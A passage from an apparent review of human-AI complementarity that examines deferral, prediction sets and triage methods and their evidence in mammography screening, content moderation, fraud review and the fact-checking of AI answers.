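The evidence that this works in practice is weak. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues trained models directly for team utility on two artificial datasets and four real ones, covering loans, credit risk, reoffending and deaths in hospital. Expected utility, calculated from the models' probabilities, usually rose, but utility calculated from actual outcomes fell on all four real datasets. For example, when a linear model predicted hospital deaths, expected utility rose from 0.69 to 0.76 while actual utility fell from 0.80 to 0.77.

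No people took part either. The simulated user was equally accurate on every case, trusted the model's stated confidence and always chose the better option.

### Narrowing the options

One response is to show the person a prediction set, a short list of possible answers from which they must choose, so that they don't have to judge how far to trust the model. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (Paat and Shen, 2025) builds on earlier systems of this kind for a single expert.

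The developer uses conformal prediction to choose which answers go on the list. The developer takes a separate set of cases with known classes and scores each one as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class, then finds a threshold that about 95% of these scores do not exceed. If the threshold is 0.9, the list for a new photograph contains every class to which the classifier gives a probability of at least 10%. On average, the list will include the correct class at least 95% of the time, provided the new cases resemble the earlier ones.

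Suppose a person looking at photographs of bears says "bear" 60% of the time, "fox" 20%, "dog" 12% and "cat" 8%. If the list leaves out "fox" and the other answers keep their relative proportions, "bear" rises to 75%. Because 5% of lists omit the correct answer, overall accuracy is about 71%, up from 60%. But someone who is right 97% of the time alone could reach at most 95% with the same lists, so a good expert needs longer ones. Paat and Shen also cite work suggesting that conformal prediction may not produce the best lists for this purpose.

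With two classes, the method reduces to deferral, because a list with one answer leaves the decision to the model and a list with both leaves it to the person, without advice. Narrowing therefore helps only when there are at least three classes, and most of the benefit of fusing bare labels also requires at least three.

Paat and Shen extend the method to several experts. Their algorithm keeps only experts whose initial answer is on the list and who are likely to be right based on their record, then typically takes a majority vote. On CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-16H, the algorithm did better than picking experts at random or favouring the majority's answer. These results come from a simulation. The recorded labels came from people who had never seen a list, so the simulation used a formula to estimate how people choose among fewer options.

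### Agreeing with people to win their trust

Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, start from the problem that a model trained to help where people are weak may make obvious mistakes where they are strong. People who notice those mistakes lose trust in the model and ignore it when they need its help.

This model assumes people follow their own judgement when they feel confident. When they are unsure, they accept the AI's advice with a probability equal to the share of confident cases on which the AI agrees with them. Suppose that on the unsure cases a person is right 50% of the time and the AI is right 85% of the time. If the AI agrees with them on 40% of the confident cases, they accept its advice 40% of the time when unsure, and their accuracy on those cases rises to 64%. If it agreed on 90%, their accuracy would rise to 81.5%.

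Amin and colleagues prove that a single model generally cannot be best at both agreeing with people and complementing them. They therefore train one model to imitate people on cases where people are confident, and another to be accurate on cases where people are unsure. For each new case, the system shows the advice of whichever model has the higher confidence, so it works without measuring the person's own confidence.

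The first test used artificial college admissions data, in which test scores were more informative for one group and school grades were more informative for another. Using two models helped most when the groups were equal in size and needed very different rules. The second test used WoofNette, a set of photographs of five everyday objects and five dog breeds. The final decisions were simulated, based on typical human errors and confidence from a pilot study. On their own, the simulated people were right 65.1% of the time.

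| Advice shown | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Model trained to agree | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Model trained to complement | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| One model trained for the team | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Switching between two models | 82.6% | 75.1% |

Switching gave the best team result, but the two models without the person scored 7.5 points higher. By the usual definition, this is a failure of complementarity, so the method makes sense only where a person must decide. The comparison with single models is also uneven, because Amin and colleagues stopped training each model at about human accuracy to leave room for a human contribution, but the two models combined were far more accurate than that. Some of the gain may therefore come from better advice rather than greater trust.

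The simulation also assumes the effect that the method exploits, since agreement raises trust by definition. When the person is confident, the advice never changes the decision and only makes them more likely to accept later advice. If a real person is confident and wrong, the system will tend to confirm the mistake.

Gao, Pang and colleagues' method learns from records of people who saw advice in different forms, rather than assuming a formula for trust. It estimates the result of each combination of three choices: whether to ask, how to present the output and how to combine the answers. It then favours the combination with the lowest expected loss, including a penalty for asking that can be changed without retraining. The records must cover the presentations it might choose, which few hospitals' data would do. They tested the method on a simulator fitted to real interactions, on recorded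 decisions by radiologists using AI and on house-price predictions. It performed about as well as the alternatives or better.

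## Evidence from medical imaging

In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) considered how a hospital with a fixed amount of doctors' time could make as few errors as possible, instead of putting a price on each human reading.

### A fixed budget of doctors' time

Let g(x) be the algorithm's expected error on case x, and let f(x, k) be the doctors' expected error after they have spent k units of effort on it. A unit can be one doctor's reading or a number of minutes. The hospital chooses which cases the algorithm decides alone and how many units, k_x, each of the other cases gets. It minimises

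(sum of g(x) over the algorithm's cases) + (sum of f(x, k_x) over the doctors' cases)

while keeping the total of all k_x within a budget B. In the ordinary deferral loss, a person's chance of being right on a case is fixed, so time saved on one patient does nothing for another. Here it can pay for a second opinion.

An exact solution would require knowing how much each case benefits from another reading. Raghu and colleagues used a simpler rule. They ranked cases by a triage score, the doctors' predicted error minus the algorithm's, and gave the highest-scoring cases to the algorithm. They divided the doctors' readings evenly among the remaining cases and gave any spare readings to the hardest ones. They tried splits ranging from no automation to full automation.

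The task was to detect, from a photograph of the retina, diabetic retinopathy (an eye disease) serious enough to need a specialist. Several doctors had graded each test photograph independently, and a grade agreed after discussion served as the correct answer. Doctors were wrong in about 5.5% of cases and the algorithm in about 4%. Dividing the cases between them in the best way reduced the error to about 3.5%, even though the doctors were more reliable than the algorithm on only about 5% of the photographs. Part of the gain came from giving doctors the cases on which the algorithm was weak, and part from giving those cases more readings. The conclusion was the same when the algorithm's grade counted alongside the doctors' grades on the cases they read, a simple form of fusion.

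The algorithm made no errors on the 44% of photographs with the highest triage scores, so a hospital that considers an algorithm's mistake far worse than a doctor's might still automate these cases. But Raghu and colleagues found the 44% by checking where the errors began in the test data, and a hospital would have to set its cut-off in advance. Even after 1,000 cases without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. On a second set of photographs with noisier reference grades, two early mistakes in one of three training runs reduced the error-free share from 24% to 10%.

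The time saved by deferral can thus be used to improve accuracy, which further weakens the idea that deferral is only about efficiency. In the hypothetical batch of 1,000 cases, handing over the 300 hard ones gave 934 correct answers and left 700 readings unused. If three people read each hard case, the task has two classes and the readers' errors are independent, a majority vote is right on 94% of the hard cases instead of 85%. The total then rises to about 961 correct answers from 900 readings, compared with 956 from 1,000 readings when every case is fused. Real readers share many mistakes, so a majority vote would improve their accuracy less, and a fusion system could also use its saved time for extra readings.

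### CoDoC: deferral around a finished product

Hospitals usually buy a classifier as a finished product that regulators have approved in a fixed form, which rules out joint training. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) described a deferral system for this situation, Complementarity-driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow (CoDoC), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in 2023.

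For each past case, CoDoC needs the classifier's confidence score, the clinicians' decision and the confirmed diagnosis. It uses these to estimate how often the clinicians and the classifier are right at each score, separately for patients with and without the disease. A weight sets how much a missed disease counts relative to a false alarm. CoDoC then defers to the clinicians at every score where, with this weighting, they do better than the classifier. Like the simpler system of Madras and colleagues, it uses no information about the scan except the score.

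Few patients in a screening programme have cancer, so the counts of cancer cases at any one classifier score are very small. CoDoC smooths these counts before comparing the clinicians with the classifier. This worked about as well as directly searching for the best thresholds when there were plenty of past cases, and it did better on new patients when past cases were few.

The main test used the records of 25,856 women screened in England, of whom 414 had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. In England, two readers interpret each mammogram, with a third opinion if needed. In the table, sensitivity is the share of cancers found, and specificity is the share of healthy women cleared.

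| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human readings per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% | 1 |
| Standard double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| CoDoC, deferring to the first reader | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |
| CoDoC, deferring to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |

The last row shows clear complementarity with a third of the usual human work. Dvijotham and colleagues report a 25% reduction in false positives, although the specificities in the table imply about 20%. They also describe deferral to a single reader as more accurate than double reading. Deferral to a single reader had slightly higher specificity, but its sensitivity was 3.2 percentage points lower, a difference of about 13 of the 414 cancers. Their tests of whether a result was no worse allowed a margin of five percentage points.

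In a test with a different classifier at a New York hospital, CoDoC raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9% while cutting human readings by 53%. Sensitivity stayed at 96.7%, but the test set contained only about 30 cancers, so one more missed cancer would have lowered it by over three percentage points.

The third setting was tuberculosis screening in Dhaka, where a chest X-ray helps to decide who should have a sputum test. Dvijotham and colleagues had records for 23,954 people and outputs from five commercial classifiers. CoDoC raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points for three of the classifiers, and required a human to read the X-rays of one in every three or four people. It brought no improvement for the two most accurate classifiers.

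To find out why, Dvijotham and colleagues allowed CoDoC up to ten separate ranges of scores for deferral and fitted it to the test answers. Even with this advantage, it hardly improved on the two classifiers. Therefore, no deferral rule based on the score alone could have helped much, though a rejector that examined the X-ray might have. A clinic could run the same check on its own records before paying radiologists to take deferred cases.

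All these results come from simulations on past records, and Google DeepMind (2023) called the medical settings hypothetical. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a similar system for grading liver scarring, which reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 73.7% to 92.0%. The radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, and the model was better at early scarring.

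### Decision referral for mammograms

Breast screening suits this division of work because many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, and only about six women in 1,000 turn out to have cancer. Joint accuracy is almost useless as a measure here, since a system that called every scan normal would be right more than 99% of the time. Researchers instead count cancers found, recalls (women called back for more tests) and interval cancers (those diagnosed between a clear result and the next screening).

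Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, proposed a form of deferral called decision referral. The classifier gives each mammogram a score for suspicion of cancer. The system classes scans below a lower threshold as normal and scans above an upper threshold as suspicious, and refers those in between to a radiologist. The table shows results for two German screening sites whose data were not used in training, with 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal scans. The three referral settings differ only in their thresholds.

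| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity | Scans correctly classed as normal with no reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | None |
| Classifier alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Referral, most automation | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Referral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Referral, least automation | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The main setting beat the average radiologist on both measures, even though the classifier alone was worse on both, because the classifier was very accurate on the scans it scored as clearly normal or clearly suspicious. Among 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer, the main setting would find one or two more cancers than a single radiologist, raise about 90 fewer false alarms and require at least 6,300 fewer readings.

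Leibig and colleagues preferred deferral to fusion, which would have saved no reading time. They first trained the classifier only to recognise cancer, then chose the thresholds based on the combined result.

The simulation assumed that nobody would check the automatic decisions. It also included only cancers that screening had found, so double reading had a sensitivity of 100% by definition. The data could not show whether the classifier would catch cancers that both readers had missed. Vara, the company that makes the system, funded the study.

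### PRAIM: routine use in Germany

Vara's commercial system uses the same two thresholds but leaves no mammogram to the AI alone. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on its use in the PRAIM study, which covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each chose whether to use the software's viewer.

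The viewer assists the radiologist in two ways. It tags the least suspicious scans, about 57% of the total, as "normal" in the work list, so the radiologist sees the model's classification before reading them. For the most suspicious 1.5%, the radiologist reads the scan first, and an alert appears only if they call it unsuspicious. The alert marks the suspicious area, and the radiologist then keeps or changes the verdict.

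After statistical adjustment, radiologists using the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with the software and 38.3 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

The adjustment was needed because some radiologists read the scans tagged normal in the new viewer and then switched to their old software for the rest, which moved cancers into the comparison group. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, and the recall rates were 44.5 and 38.4. The conclusion that the software did not increase recalls therefore depends on the adjustment. Eisemann and colleagues checked it in several ways and got similar results, but only random assignment could have removed the problem.

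Radiologists saw the alert on 2,233 scans and changed their verdict on 1,077. These changes led to 204 cancer diagnoses, 12% of the cancers found in the AI group, although the other reader might have caught some of them anyway. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were right.

The median reading time was 16 seconds for scans tagged normal, 30 seconds for untagged scans and 99 seconds for scans with an alert. Scans tagged normal would probably be quicker to read even without the tag, and the study could not measure reading times in the comparison group. These figures therefore do not show how much time the tags saved.

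Eisemann and colleagues also calculated the results if radiologists had never read the scans tagged normal. Detection would have risen by 16.7% instead of 17.6%, and recalls would have been 15% below those of the comparison group. Radiologists in the AI group had found only 20 cancers among the 154,891 scans tagged normal. With two readings per scan, they did about 15,500 readings for each cancer found, and they made about 94 needless recalls per cancer. Reading these scans makes sense only if a hospital thinks finding one more cancer is worth that many readings and needless recalls.

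Full automation may save fewer readings per missed cancer than the AI group's results suggest. In the comparison group, where radiologists filed their reports without the AI viewer, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that the software would have tagged normal. This is 0.23 per 1,000, compared with 0.13 in the AI group. The numbers are small and the groups were not random, but radiologists may look less carefully at a scan already tagged normal. If so, the 20 cancers found in the AI group understate how many full automation would miss. At the comparison group's rate, it would miss one cancer for every 8,600 readings saved.

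More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that does not always become dangerous. Their rate was 1.4 per 1,000 with the software and 0.8 without it. Eisemann and colleagues did not yet have data on interval cancers, which would help show whether the earlier detection was useful. Vara employees were also among the study's authors.

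### MASAI: one reader or two

The strongest evidence comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), which randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The software, Transpara, gives each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of scans at each level; one radiologist reads scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*).

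Radiologists see the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, they first read the scan without marks and then see the areas the software flags as suspicious. For the riskiest 1% of scans, they are told to recall the woman unless the finding is an obvious false alarm.

MASAI therefore never leaves a case entirely to the model. In Raghu and colleagues' terms, the software sets k_x, the number of human readings, to one or two. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported detection and workload in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, and Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) added the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

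| Result | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists made 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per woman screened. The small rise in recalls could be due to chance. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women had shown a smaller rise in detection, just short of statistical significance. The larger sample was therefore needed to establish the gain. The trial counted readings rather than hours, and a radiologist who knows nobody else will check a scan may take longer over it.

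The result for interval cancers is less decisive. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the interval's upper end is just below that limit. AI-supported screening was therefore no worse by that standard, but Gommers and colleagues did not show that it prevents interval cancers.

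This also affects how to interpret the statistically significant rise in sensitivity. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but the rates in the table imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (about 82 with AI and 93 without). Some of the other additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm, but finding any of them raises sensitivity.

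Hernström and colleagues give some reassurance on this point. Of the additional cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ. Most of the invasive cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and about half of the in situ cancers were high-grade. Results from later screening rounds would show how many of these cancers radiologists had simply found earlier than they otherwise would have.

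### Fusing answers in a screening programme

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to mechanical fusion because it used a fixed rule to combine independent human and AI judgements. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists read the scans without seeing the AI's results. If the AI's score exceeded a set limit, the scan went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it, and people at the meeting made the final decision.

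Eisemann and colleagues cite that study's finding that the AI combined with one radiologist detected 4% more cancers (interval 0% to 9%) than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls (3% to 6%). A person still reads every scan, but replacing one of the two readers with the AI saves human time. Fusion can therefore save time when several people usually review each case.

### Separating the time saved from the cancers found

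MASAI compared screening without AI to a combination of triage, risk scores, marks and an instruction to recall the riskiest 1%, so it cannot show directly what each part contributed. Separating the effect of triage from the rest would require four groups: triage only, the other features only, both and neither. With groups the size of MASAI's, such a trial would need about 212,000 women.

Triage reduced the number of readings, while the scores, marks and recall instruction probably account for the rise in detection. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. Removing the second reader from about nine tenths of the scans should therefore have caused a few cancers to be missed, although probably not many, since these were the lower-risk scans. Yet detection rose by 1.4 per 1,000, so these features must have more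 than made up for any loss. PRAIM's results suggest the same, since the 204 cancers found after alerts amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, close to the whole estimated gain of 1.0.

The improvement in detection therefore came mostly from assistance, while the time savings came from a rule for allocating human readings. Neither trial compared deferral with fusion. MASAI both improved detection and saved time because the standard practice it replaced required two readings for every woman, including the many whose scans were plainly normal. The same triage rule would save no time in a programme with one reader per scan, which is common in the United States.

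The gains from assistance contrast with the results of Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, in which radiologists who saw AI predictions did no better on average. Timing may explain the difference. PRAIM's alerts and MASAI's marks appeared after the radiologist had looked at the scan, so they could not influence the radiologist's first judgement. But the tasks and software also differed, and in MASAI the radiologists knew the risk score from the start, so timing may not be the explanation.

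The trials also do not test whether a model should learn to complement people, because the developers trained the classifiers to recognise cancer and the thresholds were set afterwards. Transpara is a partial exception, because its training data included earlier mammograms on which a cancer was visible but radiologists had missed it. Such examples may teach a classifier to find the cancers that radiologists tend to miss, as joint training would, but Transpara's training is not known to have included any measure of how well the classifier and radiologists perform together.

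The evidence for handing whole cases to the model is much weaker than that for removing a second reader, because it comes from simulations on past records. But CoDoC, decision referral and the PRAIM calculation all suggest that programmes could automate more than half of their scans with little or no loss. A prospective trial would have to leave some women's scans entirely to software and then wait about two years to count interval cancers. MASAI began in April 2021 and reported its final results in January 2026, so even the best evidence describes software more than five years old.

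## Evidence from content moderation, fraud review and the checking of AI outputs

Social media platforms have far fewer reviewers for their workload than European screening programmes, which have enough radiologists to read every mammogram twice. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook's 2023 figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about four million posts a month per reviewer. A platform therefore cannot combine a human judgement with the model's on every post. It has to leave almost all posts to the model and choose carefully which few its reviewers see.

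### Deferral with a review queue

The ordinary deferral loss does not account for the time a person takes to answer. On a platform, a deferred post waits for a reviewer, and a harmful post left online does damage in the meantime. Lykouris and Weng therefore model three decisions. When a post arrives, the algorithm provisionally keeps or removes it and decides whether to add it to a review queue. When a reviewer is free, the algorithm chooses which waiting post to show them. The reviewer can then reverse the provisional decision.

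The algorithm can detect a post's type, for instance that it contains a sensitive word, but not whether that particular post is harmful. Platforms typically send a post for review if its estimated harm lies between two fixed thresholds, which can waste reviewers' time. Suppose half the posts of type A do one unit of harm per hour and half do one unit of good. Their average harm is zero, and keeping or removing them all loses half a unit per post per hour. Among posts of type B, a fifth do ten units of harm per hour and the rest do one unit of good. Their average harm is 1.2 units, so the algorithm should remove them all, which loses 0.8 units of good per post per hour. With thresholds close to zero, the platform would send type A for review, although reviewing type B would prevent more loss.

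Lykouris and Weng's algorithm, BACID, multiplies this hourly loss by the number of hours people would see the post and by a fixed weight. It adds the post to the queue if the result is at least the number of posts of the same type already waiting. If both types stay visible for 40 hours and the weight is 0.5, BACID admits a type A post when no more than 10 type A posts are waiting, and a type B post when no more than 16 type B posts are waiting. The queue therefore acts as a query cost that rises when reviewers are busy and falls when they are idle.

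Lykouris and Weng compare policies with an idealised policy with the same reviewing capacity. If the platform leaves every post to the model, or sends every post to people, its excess loss can grow in proportion to the longest time a post stays visible. BACID's excess loss grows at most with the square root of that time, so a 100-fold increase multiplies the bound by only 10. They prove that no deterministic policy can improve on this square-root growth.

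### Reviewing a post to learn from it

Human reviews also supply the labels the model learns from, so the model gets no label for a post that nobody reviews. If it wrongly predicts that a type of post is harmless on average, and nobody reviews those posts, it will keep making the same mistake.

A standard remedy is to assign each review the highest value the data plausibly allow, which leads the algorithm to try uncertain options. Lykouris and Weng show that this is not enough, because it counts only the benefit to the post under review and ignores better decisions about later posts. In one simulation, one type of post stayed visible only briefly, so reviewing any single post of that type never seemed worthwhile, and the algorithm never learned that the type was harmful.

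The proposed solution is a second queue for posts whose type might be either harmful or harmless on average. Reviewers take posts from this queue first, but it holds at most one post at a time, so learning uses little of their capacity. A hospital or bank could similarly reserve a few human readings for the cases the model would learn most from.

The evidence for these algorithms consists of proofs and simulations. Both assume that reviewers are always right, so sending a post to a person can cause delay but never a wrong decision. Real moderators make mistakes and may tire, which would make some reviews less valuable.

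### When the model becomes less reliable

*Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) adds the possibility that the model suddenly gets worse, perhaps because fraudsters have changed tactics. Under its analysis, the system should hand a case to a reviewer only if the expected cost of the model's errors exceeds the cost of the review plus the cost of delaying other cases.

Suppose a wrong decision costs 20 and a review costs 1. If delay costs another 0.5, people should review every case where the model's chance of error is above 7.5%. If a long queue raises the cost of delay to 4, that cutoff rises to 25%. Wang and Rachev prove that the threshold on the model's risk score should rise as the queue grows and fall when the model becomes less reliable. The queue can then absorb a temporary surge of risky cases while engineers repair the model.

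This works only while reviewers can keep up. If 1,000 cases arrive each hour and reviewers can handle 50, they can take 5% of cases in the long run. If the change makes 8% of cases too risky to automate, the queue grows by 30 cases an hour. The company then has to accept more errors, hire more reviewers or slow the flow of cases. Wang and Rachev's cost formula also leaves out reviewers' errors.

### Fraud review with incomplete records

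Leitão, Alves and colleagues study deferral in fraud detection. Most of them work for Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, so they know the practical obstacles but also have a commercial interest in the subject. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, they describe a system in which analysts see only a small share of purchases, such as the hardest 5%.

The company's records therefore contain human answers only to the hard cases. These answers may be a poor guide to how the analysts would do on other cases, so a model cannot reliably fill in the missing answers for training. The records also do not show whether a declined purchase was fraudulent. Fraudsters change tactics in response to the system, so it needs regular retraining, and the new records have the same gaps.

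Leitão and colleagues also object to joint training because fraud analysts often see the model's score before they decide, and joint training can make that score least useful on the cases analysts review.

Their later system, DeCCaF, from *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, needs only one analyst's answer per past case. A classifier learns to recognise fraud, and a separate model estimates how likely each analyst is to be right on a given case. That model learns from the whole team's answers and takes the analyst's identity as an input, so it can use what analysts have in common. A solver then assigns a batch of cases at once, within each analyst's limit for the day.

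Assigning a batch of cases together can prevent mistakes that a case-by-case rule would make. Suppose two analysts have time for one case each. Ana has a 95% chance of being right on the first case and a 90% chance on the second. Ben's chances are 90% and 60%. A rule that gives each case in turn to the best available analyst sends the first to Ana and the second to Ben, for an average of 1.55 correct answers. Giving the first to Ben and the second to Ana raises the average to 1.80.

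### What DeCCaF gained

The Feedzai researchers tested DeCCaF on a public dataset of one million artificial bank account applications modelled on real ones. In this dataset, 1.1% of applications were fraudulent. A first model flagged suspicious applications, and only these went to the deferral system, which divided them among a classifier and nine simulated analysts. The analysts' errors depended on the details of each application.

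A missed fraud usually costs far more than a false alarm, so the table shows the average cost of errors per 100 alerts, measured in units of the cost of one missed fraud. The older deferral method trains a separate model for each analyst and assigns cases one at a time.

| Legitimate applications flagged | One missed fraud costs as much as | Classifier alone | Random assignment | Older deferral method | DeCCaF |
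|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88 false alarms | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 18 false alarms | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 3.5 false alarms | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 88 false alarms | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 18 false alarms | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 3.5 false alarms | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

The researchers report an average saving of 8.4%, which is close to DeCCaF's lead over the older method in the table. In the top row, DeCCaF's advantage over random assignment could be due to chance. The older method did no better than random assignment in three of the six settings, so a deferral system with poor estimates of its analysts can take a lot of work and bring no benefit.

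The researchers attribute the gain to modelling the analysts together, but unlike the older method, DeCCaF also assigned whole batches, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects. They also required the classifier to decide roughly a tenth of the alerts, the same share as each analyst. The test therefore shows the value of matching cases to decision-makers, but not how much human time deferral could save. The test did not include fusion.

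Such a system could also be unfair to its best analysts. If they receive the hardest cases, their error rates will rise, and an employer who compares error rates may conclude that they are getting worse. The researchers suggest giving every analyst some random cases, which would allow a fair comparison and provide better data for retraining.

### Checking facts in AI answers

In some work, people review cases mainly to make the results more accurate. For example, AI developers use ratings of their models' answers to train and evaluate those models. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied one such task at Google DeepMind. Raters judged whether single sentences from answers by Gemini, the company's language model, were factually accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from a realistic sample of answers, and high-quality human raters supplied the reference labels.

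The AI rater splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. It repeats this process 50 times per sentence. Its answer is the most common verdict, and its confidence is the share of valid runs that gave that verdict. This confidence was fairly well calibrated.

Jain and colleagues then used a simple form of deferral. They kept the AI's verdict if its confidence was above 62%, and people recruited online decided the other 280 sentences by majority vote. These people worked without help in one version and saw the AI's search results and selected quotations in another.

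| Arrangement | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of several people | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| Deferral to people without help | 89.3% |
| Deferral to people who see the evidence | 91.3% |

Both forms of deferral were significantly more accurate than the AI alone, although people were much less accurate than the AI overall. On the 280 sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the unaided majority 71.3%, so deferral picked out a part of the task on which people were still better. Evidence raised the majority's accuracy to 84.5%.

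The improvement took a lot of human work. At an average of 5.5 ratings each, the 280 sentences need about 1,540 ratings. Without help, raters prevent about 30 errors, or one for every 50 ratings. With the evidence, they prevent about 67, or one for every 23.

### Why evidence worked better than a verdict

Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of assistance with no assistance, using separate groups of people. Only the combination of search results and selected quotations significantly improved individual accuracy on the 280 sentences.

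When the AI's verdict was right, showing people this evidence without the verdict raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did even better when the AI was right, at about 85%, but significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. Adding the AI's confidence did not solve this. Since the AI was wrong on about 40% of these sentences, the harm largely cancelled the benefit.

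A likely explanation is that the AI's search is often useful even when its conclusion is not. Suppose a sentence gives the wrong year for a treaty, and the AI finds the right web page but misreads the date. Someone shown only a quotation from the page can notice the correct year, but may stop checking if also shown a fluent argument that the sentence is accurate. Jain and colleagues could not test this directly, because they recorded whether the final verdict was right but not whether each search result was.

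Search results without selected quotations made no clear difference, and neither did a debate format. In the debate, people saw one AI argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate, and they may have ignored both arguments. The debate contained twice as much text as any other format, and the AI had not been trained to argue for both sides.

Deferral also changes which type of assistance is best. On sentences where the AI is confident and usually right, the AI's verdict does less harm, and some of the fuller formats worked better. A company that tests types of assistance on all its cases may therefore choose the wrong one for the cases deferred to its reviewers.

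### How practice changed the result

In a later round, the same pool of people had become better at checking facts without help, with individual accuracy rising from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. Showing them evidence no longer made a significant difference on the 280 hard sentences, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence together made them significantly less accurate.

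Some of the two-point gain from 89.3% to 91.3% probably came from practice. The people who produced the 91.3% result could have taken part in earlier rounds, while the 89.3% came from the first round. Deferral to practised people without help reached 90.3%. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they reported the results, so a new set might show a smaller gain from deferral.

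### Agents that decide when to involve a person

A language-model agent works through a task in many steps and can choose at each one whether to involve a person. The model makes this choice itself, without a separate rejector. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how the choice relates to the model's ability in *Who Takes the Lead?*

An agent and a person each controlled a marker in a small maze, and they succeeded as soon as either marker reached the exit. Only one marker could move each turn. The agent could move its own marker, ask the person to move in a suggested direction, or hand over the move without a suggestion. The agent's marker started two steps closer to the exit than the person's, two steps farther away, or at the same distance. The table shows how often each model gave the first move to the person.

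| Model | Mazes solved alone | Agent closer | Same distance | Person closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 98% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command A+ | 100% | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Command R | 22% | 30% | 55% | 42.5% |

The three capable models involved the person mainly when it would save moves. Command R, a much weaker model from 2024, involved the person almost regardless of who was closer. Averaged over the three situations, it gave the person the first move 42.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for GPT 5.6 Sol. How often an agent involves the person is therefore a poor measure of how well it collaborates.

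None of the models handed over the first move without suggesting a direction. The agent could see the whole maze and the person only part of it, so the person contributed a better position but no additional knowledge or judgement. An agent that asks for moves in a maze may still fail to notice that a user's instructions lack an important fact. Only four people took part, all of whom had co-written the paper, and four models are too few to show that greater ability causes better choices. Li and colleagues also cite HiL-Bench, a 2026 benchmark of whether agents know when to ask for help.

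### What people add when the model is better on average

People's advantage on the 280 low-confidence sentences could disappear as models improve. If a newer AI were right on more than 71% of them, giving them to people who have no practice or help would lower accuracy.

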